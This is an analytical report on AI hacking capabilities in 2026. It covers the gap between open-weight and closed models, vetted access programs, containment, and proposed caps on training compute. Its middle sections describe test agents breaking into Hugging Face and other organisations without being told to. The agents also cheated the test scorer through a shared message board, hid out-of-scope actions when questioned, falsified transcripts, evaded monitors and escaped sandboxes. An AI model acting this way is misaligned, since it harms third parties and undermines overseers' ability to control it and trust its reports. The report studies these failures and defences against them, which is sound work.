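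GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking when it was released. AISI's overall estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap therefore comes from GLM-5.2, with the lower figure based on the short tasks and the higher one on the ranges. In AISI's unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

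AISI trusts the range result less because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. If planning was the problem, better software around the model might help it get further. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But the ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder for all the models to attack.

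The study's evidence is weakest for the most dangerous skills. Only eight of the short tasks were at expert level, and neither open-weight model was as good as Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could try V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the point where it usually stalls.

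### Other estimates of the gap

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. It judged that the model probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

| Who estimated it | What the estimate covers | Gap or forecast |
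|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | When many other companies would have models like Mythos | 6 to 12 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's May figure is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Defenders who planned around that general figure would expect to have less time than Epoch's later hacking index suggests. The gap in hacking may be wider because closed models jumped ahead in April.

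These gaps run from the release of a closed model to the release of a comparable open one. Defenders who have to wait for approval start later, so they get less time. Most Glasswing members joined in June, about two months after Mythos Preview came out.

### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

An open-weight model has finished the attack on AISI's range, but far less reliably than Claude Mythos. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten runs in April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version succeeded in six, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

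Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model finished the range once in ten runs.

| Model | Weights | Finished runs, out of 10 | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Closed | 3 | 22 |
| Most capable American models by August | Closed | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |
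| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 | 17 |

Each model had only ten runs, so the difference between one success and three could easily be luck. The average number of steps is better evidence, and it puts Kimi K3 slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 and well behind Mythos Preview. The two institutes still concluded from one success that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

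Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never ran code of its choice on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

GLM-5.3 closed most of that distance to Mythos Preview. Kumari reports that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. These are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

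√(2 × 0.129 × 0.871 / 410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points, where 0.129 is the average of the two rates. The actual difference is 1.5 points, so the test doesn't show that either model is better. The uncertainty is really larger than this, because the attempts involve repeated tries at the same 41 flaws.

The result may overstate GLM-5.3's ability. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and a newer model is more likely to have been trained on the answers, which is why OpenAI distrusted GPT-6 Astra's perfect score. Anthropic's other tests help address this concern. On its own benchmark of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. The model combined them into an exploit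 that could read any file on a computer whose user opened a malicious web page. It can't have memorised flaws that nobody knew about, although the researchers' skill may have contributed.

Irregular, the security lab that also tested GPT-6 Astra, obtained a more modest result. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the lab's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and mentions memorised code as a caveat.

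Epoch's October estimate leaves it unclear whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview across all kinds of hacking. It puts GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. That means January or February if counted from GLM-5.3's August release, before Mythos Preview, or March or April if counted from the October estimate, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The safest conclusion is that GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but the evidence on whole-network attacks still favours Mythos Preview.

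Anthropic's June forecast was therefore too slow in the respect that matters most. On 29 September, less than four months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with these skills "have now arrived". The forecast was about many companies, and GLM-5.3 comes from only one, but one is enough when anyone can download the model. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months was more accurate, since counting from April gives a date between August and November.

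These comparisons measure what each model can do without its safeguards. UK AISI / CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models for their tests. An attacker without vetted access can't do that, and GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards answers almost no advanced hacking requests. For such an attacker, an open-weight model can be the most useful one available even when it is months behind. Some researchers complain about the limits on their own access for the same reason.

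### Spotting a flaw, searching for one and exploiting it

The security firm AISLE claimed that small, cheap models had reproduced some of the findings Anthropic announced with Mythos Preview. If so, attackers didn't have to wait for GLM-5.3. How much the claim proves depends on what the small models were given, because explaining what is wrong with a single faulty function is much easier than finding the fault in an entire operating system.

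False alarms account for part of the difference. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A small model that recognises the flaw 90% of the time when shown the right function would look excellent in a test on that function alone. But if it also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound functions, a search of the whole program produces about 500 false alarms and, most of the time, one real finding, and someone has to check them all.

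A better model would raise fewer false alarms, and software around a weaker model can also narrow the search. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested models on a common flaw in web applications, where the program fails to check that a user has the right to see a record. A customer might change a number in a web address and get another customer's invoice. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model 37%. The score, called F1, combines the share of reports that are right with the share of flaws found, so both models still made many mistakes. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found, roughly an eighth as much as frontier models. Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, said the software that pointed the model at the right code made a larger difference than the choice of model.

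Dennison didn't think this made GLM-5.2 a rival to Mythos. He said that detection "was never the party trick" and that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a suspicion into a working exploit. Epoch AI, in a separate analysis of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. On this evidence, Mythos Preview still had its main advantage over open-weight models in April, even if AISLE's claim was entirely correct. GLM-5.3 removed much of that advantage a few months later.

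Attackers often don't have to search for flaws, because a published fix shows them which code was faulty. A model can then do the first half of the job even if it is only good at understanding flaws in code that someone else has singled out. In October, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. They got working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed at most one click from the victim.

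Anthropic got a cheaper result with GLM-5.3-Flash. Starting from public information about one recent Chrome flaw and another known one, the model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human work. The two prices aren't comparable, because the targets and starting points differed, but even the higher one is small compared with what a criminal group could gain from a browser exploit.

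### How much a head start is worth

The value of the months before an open-weight model catches up depends on how fast defenders make repairs. Suppose they fix 15% of the remaining serious flaws each month, and that a flaw counts as fixed only when users have installed the patch. After m months, the share still open is

0.85^m

which is 52% after 4 months, 32% after 7 and 14% after 12. The figure of 15% is invented, and it matters as much as the number of months.

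| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Open after 4 months | Open after 7 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% | 54% |
| 15% | 52% | 32% | 14% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 1% |

Fewer flaws remain after 4 months at a 30% repair rate than after 7 months at 15%. To make the most of a short head start, a developer should therefore spend money on repairs as well as on keeping the model secret. Even 15% looks optimistic for volunteer projects, since only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a known patch by November.

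The actual head start on exploit writing was about five months, from Mythos Preview's announcement to the release of GLM-5.3. If the original Glasswing partners fixed 15% of their remaining serious flaws each month, they would have had 44% left when GLM-5.3 came out. Members who joined in June had about three months and, at the same rate, would have had 61% left. A company that was never admitted would have had to rely on other models and on patches from its suppliers.

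New code also brings new flaws. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 serious flaws and fixes 15% of those remaining each month. If its programmers add 30 a month, it will have about 456 after 7 months, instead of the 321 it would have with no new flaws. The total will level off at 200 (30 / 0.15), where the company fixes flaws as fast as it adds them. It can get below that by fixing flaws faster or catching more before release.

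The share of flaws that remain also makes defenders look safer than they are, because an attacker may need only one. If a product starts with ten serious flaws and each has an independent 32% chance of being open after 7 months, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.68^10 ≈ 98%

Even after 12 months, the risk would be 78%. In practice it is lower, because many flaws are useless by themselves or are behind a firewall that keeps attackers away. But a defender can fix most of the flaws in a product before the open-weight model arrives, and someone may still be able to break into it.

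Defenders therefore also need to use the head start to build protections that don't depend on any one patch. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to act. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to restrict strong hacking models to well-meaning users, and agreed with that view.

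### Should developers publish the weights?

The argument against publishing weights is strongest for a model that is clearly better at hacking than any already available. If the developer misjudges the risk, it can't correct the mistake, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic can tighten a classifier overnight or withdraw a model. Criminals were already interested in GLM-5.2, which is weaker than GLM-5.3. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards.

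Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. The head-start calculation supports him, because publishing a model gives both sides the same tool on the same day, while defenders still have months of repairs to make.

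Defenders still have good reasons to want open-weight models. A bank can run one on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send unfixed code to another company or accept 30 days of data retention. No developer can change or discontinue the bank's downloaded copy, and no government can suspend it the way the United States suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

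Some defenders already depend on these models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, and it does depend on other organisations adopting the defence quickly. The software company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier security work, and Cisco has released its own open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities in code.

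The closed programs also can't replace open-weight models, because they reach too few of the defenders who need such tools. A volunteer who can't pay for a closed model may be able to afford V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $0.28 per task for V4-Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Events since GLM-5.3's release haven't settled the argument. More than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. In late October, developers disclosed a rush of critical flaws, including some in GitLab, a service that stores companies' code, and people began to talk of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expects an expensive adjustment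 period for the software industry, and still thinks open-weight models provide some balance.

A rise in disclosures could come from attackers using GLM-5.3 or from defenders searching harder, and the count of new flaws doesn't show which model found them. VulnCheck's count of attacks on AI-discovered flaws can't measure GLM-5.3's effect either, because it covers the first half of 2026, before the model existed. A useful count would track the same kinds of flaws before and after GLM-5.3's release and record how many of them attackers exploited, and how soon.

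The case for restricting a model also depends on what people can already download. Withholding another model as good as GLM-5.3 would deny defenders a choice of supplier but do little to hinder criminals, who can already use GLM-5.3. It would be much more valuable to withhold the first open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Cyber, because that would preserve vetted defenders' current lead.

Delaying the release of a model's weights would be a compromise between publishing them at once and never publishing them. Z.ai tried a short delay with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners evaluate the model for two weeks before it released the weights. If those partners fixed 15% of their remaining flaws each month, they would fix about 8% in two weeks and 39% in three months. Three months would also leave time to warn the makers of widely used software. But defenders outside the group would have to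 wait those three months for a tool they could afford.

A developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so a longer delay would probably need rules that cover Chinese and American companies alike. Such rules would be as hard to arrange as a shared limit on training compute, and the United States hasn't yet asked even its own developers to wait. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed models' hacking capabilities, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open models.

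## Does vetting users help when a model attacks on its own?

Vetting users does very little against a model that attacks without being told to. Vetted access is based on the assumption that the danger comes from the user, so a strong hacking model is safe enough if the user is honest. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations during tests, although nobody had asked them to. The developers were running these tests themselves, so there was no customer to vet.

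In misuse, a person directs a model to do harm. In unauthorised model action, a model given a legitimate task attacks a target that nobody with authority approved. Suppose a tester asks an agent to attack a payroll server. This is misuse if the tester lied about owning the server. But if the tester does own it and the agent goes on to break into a supplier's network in search of a password, the agent has acted without authority, even though the tester was honest. When OpenAI opened its Daybreak tiers in August, it warned that reduced safeguards brought added risk, "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

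### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, with its usual classifiers off to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype carried out the attack that followed. The prototype, which the company never meant to release, did most of it.

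Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that made no progress with the intended method looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service for downloading software.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.) They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI describes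 the attack as a search for the answers. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. Many joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own test until 20 July, although it had seen several warnings.

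| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Its report mentions no response |
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over the shared software service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and resumed testing on 7 July |
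| 19 July | Suspicious activity inside its network | Investigated, then told Hugging Face the next day and began containment |

An access program could still have helped the victim. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models hindered its analysis. Approval for defensive work might have removed that obstacle, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it in advance, because even a two-day review is too slow for a company already under attack.

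### Similar incidents elsewhere

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported this in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), adding that malicious software published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Like the Hugging Face attack, these breaches did not occur through customer access, so no user vetting applied.

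The AI Security Institute then had its own incident while comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. CyberScoop links the incident to 10 of the runs and quotes the institute's description of "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". One agent tried to get a malicious change into an open-source project.

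The software developer Simon Willison was surprised only by the set-up. He noted that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. Most of the reported actions came from Mythos 5, but OpenAI counted two by its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

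Three organisations with different models and test set-ups had the same kind of failure within a few months, so it is hard to blame the Hugging Face attack on one unusual prototype. AISI had already found in July that every model it tested sometimes took prohibited or out-of-scope actions to complete a hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such actions in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Axios reported that the models often did not disclose these actions when questioned afterwards, so a red team can't rely on an agent's own account of which systems it touched.

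### Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises software to reach the people who rely on it. In September, AISI reported how often models did this without being asked, in a test with only simulated targets. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

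This result is awkward for OpenAI, which says Astra is better aligned than Sol, based partly on a simulation of its staff's everyday programming work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by a software security company, reports 34 flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks with Astra, and 73 with Sol. In one flagged case, Astra took a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a script to get round a safeguard on a live system.

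Both results can be right. The programming tasks rarely call for hacking, while AISI's test gave the model a hacking job and a tempting shortcut. AISI also counted completed attacks, and the rate of completion depends on skill as well as on how often the model tries:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

In an invented example, a model that tries to attack in 40% of runs and succeeds in 16% of its attempts completes an attack in 6.4% of runs. A better-behaved but more skilful model that tries in 32% of runs and succeeds in 90% of them completes an attack in 28.8%. If skill rises faster than restraint, successful attacks increase even though the model is better aligned. AISI's figures don't establish that this happened with Astra, but they do show that fewer attempts don't prove less danger.

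### Why approved users have more to worry about

Most customers never use these models under the conditions of the July test. The versions they use have classifiers that block hacking requests, training to refuse many others, and standing instructions from the developer to stay within bounds. Developers built the classifiers and refusals mainly to stop misuse, but these also limit unauthorised action by the model, because it can't carry out an attack if its safeguards block the outputs it needs. OpenAI says its customer classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe.

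Approved users have less of this protection because their tiers loosen the classifiers, the refusals or both. They therefore work in conditions closer to those of the July test than ordinary customers do, and they give the model the kind of task on which the agents went wrong.

The remaining classifiers may not detect when an agent strays out of scope, because it can use the same commands on a forbidden target as on a permitted one. The agent's instructions need to specify which systems the red team may attack, and something outside the model needs to stop it from reaching the others. Anthropic requires a limit on outbound network connections for Red Team Access. This limit protects against the threat better than Anthropic's identity checks do, because an agent can't attack the supplier's network if it can't connect to it.

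OpenAI similarly tells Daybreak customers to run security work in a sandbox with no route to live systems or the open internet, to test the sandbox regularly, and to specify which systems and actions are authorised. It also recommends auto-review, its automatic check on risky actions. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI also found that agents in ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope infrastructure with its product instructions and software than with the sparse instructions it uses in research.

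These measures could help an approved team a lot, but mostly if the team uses them. A firm that connects its own tool to a model through the API may not have the instructions that OpenAI writes for Codex. A penetration tester also can't always work in a sandbox, because clients often pay to have their live systems tested. OpenAI's authorisation checks on GPT-6 Cyber cover some of the customers who don't follow the advice.

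### GPT-6 Cyber's scope test

OpenAI also trains its models to stay within bounds. To measure the result, it built a version of ExploitGym with a honeypot, a tempting service outside the agent's task that the agent should leave alone.

| Model | Runs in which it attacked the out-of-scope service |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, without deployment safety instructions | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber, without deployment safety instructions | 0.07% |
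| GPT-6 Cyber, with them | 0% |

The figures come from OpenAI, and Help Net Security and ETV Bharat reported them in November. The fall from 5.51% to 0.07% is nearly 80-fold, which is far too large to be sampling error.

It is less certain how well the test predicts the model's behaviour in other situations. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulated evaluation based on the same incident. The model may therefore have learned to stay within scope in this scenario but not in general. A fairer test would use a kind of temptation that didn't appear in training, such as AISI's simulated maintainers.

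A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The Insider reports that this still worries OpenAI, which tries to make its tests resemble real use. The company had already added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Even if 0.07% is accurate, it is a rate per run, and customers will run these agents many times. In 10,000 runs without the safety instructions, about seven would attack something out of scope. In July OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and one set up the main message board that hundreds of others later used. When agents can recruit one another, whether any misbehave independently matters more than how many do.

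### How much containment could do

Vetting users can't replace a limit on training compute when the threat is a model that attacks on its own, because vetting takes effect only when a customer seeks access. By then the developer has already trained the model and run it thousands of times. Until that point, protection has to come from containment, which means isolating the model, monitoring it and having a reliable way to stop a run.

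Parts of the July failure look fixable. Agents shared a login unnecessarily, and staff let a test continue after an alarm. Since then, OpenAI has required high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent network barriers. The most severe alerts from its monitoring of agents' actions and reasoning now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default may help more than better detection would, because someone did receive the alert of 27 June.

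OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, already knowing what to look for. Such monitoring also depends on agents' reasoning and records being honest, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. The two accounts of the July incident also differ on whether the records were reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

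Isolation has to contain models that are good at escaping it. Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models escaped from isolated virtual environments and ran code on the host computers. OpenAI used the findings to fix the weaknesses, a good defensive use of the model, but the next model may find others. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

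People also make mistakes when they set up tests. AISI now runs at least some of its tests with the internet off, but in a recent one it gave the models more access to a simulated company network than it intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 23 uninterrupted runs. The error spoiled part of the measurement, but the models could not reach a real target because they had no outside connection. Cutting the connection completely is therefore more dependable than filtering it. The Insider reports that OpenAI also cut its models off from the internet when it resumed training in October after a second pause.

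Developers can't keep a model disconnected once customers need it to work on real networks, and strict isolation at OpenAI doesn't prevent attacks by a less careful developer's model. Containment is still reasonable before release, provided somebody checks it. METR and Redwood's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned repairs, so the evidence that the new barriers work still comes mainly from OpenAI. Outside testers could provide a stronger check by having the most capable available model try to escape, on a network where success could do no harm, and repeating the test before each new model's evaluations begin.

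## Would a limit on training compute do better?

A cap on training compute would protect better than vetted access against hacking models that nobody has trained yet, if the United States and China both enforced it and training them didn't come to require much less compute. It would offer far less protection against GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5 and GLM-5.3, which already exist. No government has tried a cap, so the case for one rests on argument and calculation, while the access programs have produced ten months of results.

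### Stopping a model before it exists

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) uses this difference as the basis for much of its case for capping training compute. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. A government can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but finding every small cluster that could run a stolen or published model would be much harder.

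Deleting a dangerous model later is an unreliable alternative. Developers save many copies during training, spread over many chips, and the weights of the best open models fill only about a terabyte. Even a developer that destroyed every copy couldn't prove it to a rival country. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

A cap also applies to all developers, whatever they plan to do with their models. OpenAI, which sells access, and Z.ai, which publishes weights, would face the same limit. Under vetted access, one developer that publishes weights can undo the others' precautions, as Z.ai largely did for exploit writing. Inspectors enforcing a cap don't have to judge whether a testing firm is a front or an employee has a grudge. Because a cap would keep some models from being trained, it would also reduce the risk that one breaks out of a test and carries out another attack like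 the one on Hugging Face.

MIRI's researchers accept that people may eventually be able to harden all critical systems, but they expect an earlier period in which models can attack systems that nobody has hardened yet. Anthropic has reported 4,458 open-source flaws with no known patch, which suggests that this period has begun. The risk during this period weakens the obvious argument against a limit, which is that society should use strong models to repair its software and then live with them.

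### MIRI's draft agreement

Draft treaties for a cap go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which includes Barnett, has published a recent draft with specific numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition with the following limits.

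| What the rule covers | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| New training | 10^22 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected compute, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| New training | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, including models older than the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Connected AI chips | The equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip | The owner must keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

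The drafters chose these numbers to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), which they think could wipe out humanity. They mention large-scale cyberattacks only as one of several other dangers that a halt would reduce. Nobody has worked out what the limits would be if hacking were the only concern.

MIRI's proposed ban on new training starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's limit would have stopped both models, but a cap at the EU's threshold would have allowed them. The drafters explain that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and that a low limit leaves room for later gains in efficiency.

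They describe their numbers as best guesses and include ways to change them. A technical body would propose new thresholds, and either country could veto them. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days. The director-general could also exempt particular projects from the ban under supervision, for example in medicine or self-driving cars. The examples don't include cyber defence, and a model that finds flaws for defenders would be hard to present as safe.

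Everyone could go on using existing models, so hospitals and software makers would keep the tools they had when the agreement began, including any they got through a vetted access program.

### Checking the chips

Inspectors can count chips, which gives a cap an advantage over rules about what software may do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that most AI chips are NVIDIA designs, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and that TSMC's most important machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. Under the draft agreement, verification would work as follows:

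1. Within 120 days, each country finds all its clusters above the 16-chip limit, moves them into declared facilities, and registers the location, type and quantity of the chips.
2. Inspectors monitor the factories that make AI chips and track each new chip to its buyer.
3. Inspectors with physical access to the facilities check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
4. If a country suspects cheating, it can ask for an inspection at short notice. The United States and China also keep watch with their own intelligence services.

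The 16-chip limit would make a forbidden run very slow on an undeclared cluster. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take

10^24 / (0.4 × 1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years. But a run of 10^23 FLOP, the limit for further training of a finished model, would take only six months. Someone could also split a run between several small clusters. If they lost no time to slow connections, five clusters could complete 10^24 FLOP in a year, on chips that cost about $2.5 million in 2025. A successful ransomware gang might be able to afford that.

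The draft forbids owners from linking small clusters in this way, but enforcing the ban requires detecting violations. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters, asking internet providers to look for data transfers that suggest linking, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. MIRI has since studied the problem separately in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

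Telling training from ordinary use is also difficult if the owner wants to keep its data secret. Chips could one day report which of the two they are doing, but the technology isn't yet secure against a state that wants to cheat. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which large clusters would work only with authorisation. Until something like that exists, inspectors would need regular physical access. If the monitoring still wasn't trustworthy, countries might have to switch the chips off, which would also take existing models away from defenders.

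### How well compute predicts hacking skill

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether training compute is a good guide to danger. In May of that year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as an initial filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely. In July, the AI researcher Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her reason, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly.

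Later work mostly falls between these positions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) supports thresholds as a simple but imprecise way of selecting models for scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that they remain useful for a first screening but aren't enough on their own. Neither conclusion strongly supports a cap, because a cap needs a more exact number than screening does.

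Compute is probably a worse guide to hacking skill than to general ability, because hacking skill also depends on the training data. The developer of the Beam model says it removed collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack methods from its training data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's performance on 50 hacking challenges as "competent but clearly bounded". This doesn't prove that removing the data limited Beam's performance, because the developer also trained it to refuse such requests. The proper comparison would be with a version trained with the data left in. But developers evidently have some choice about how good their models are at hacking.

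Companies also specialise in different skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined the results of many tests into one score for each model, then compared each result with what that score predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and some Gemini models did worse. The pattern was reversed on a test that used images. Programming is closely related to hacking, so two models trained with the same compute could differ a good deal in how much they help an attacker.

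A developer can also add hacking skill after the main training, using little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts such fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, which would fit within MIRI's limit. A criminal group could therefore fine-tune an existing open-weight model for hacking without breaking the rule.

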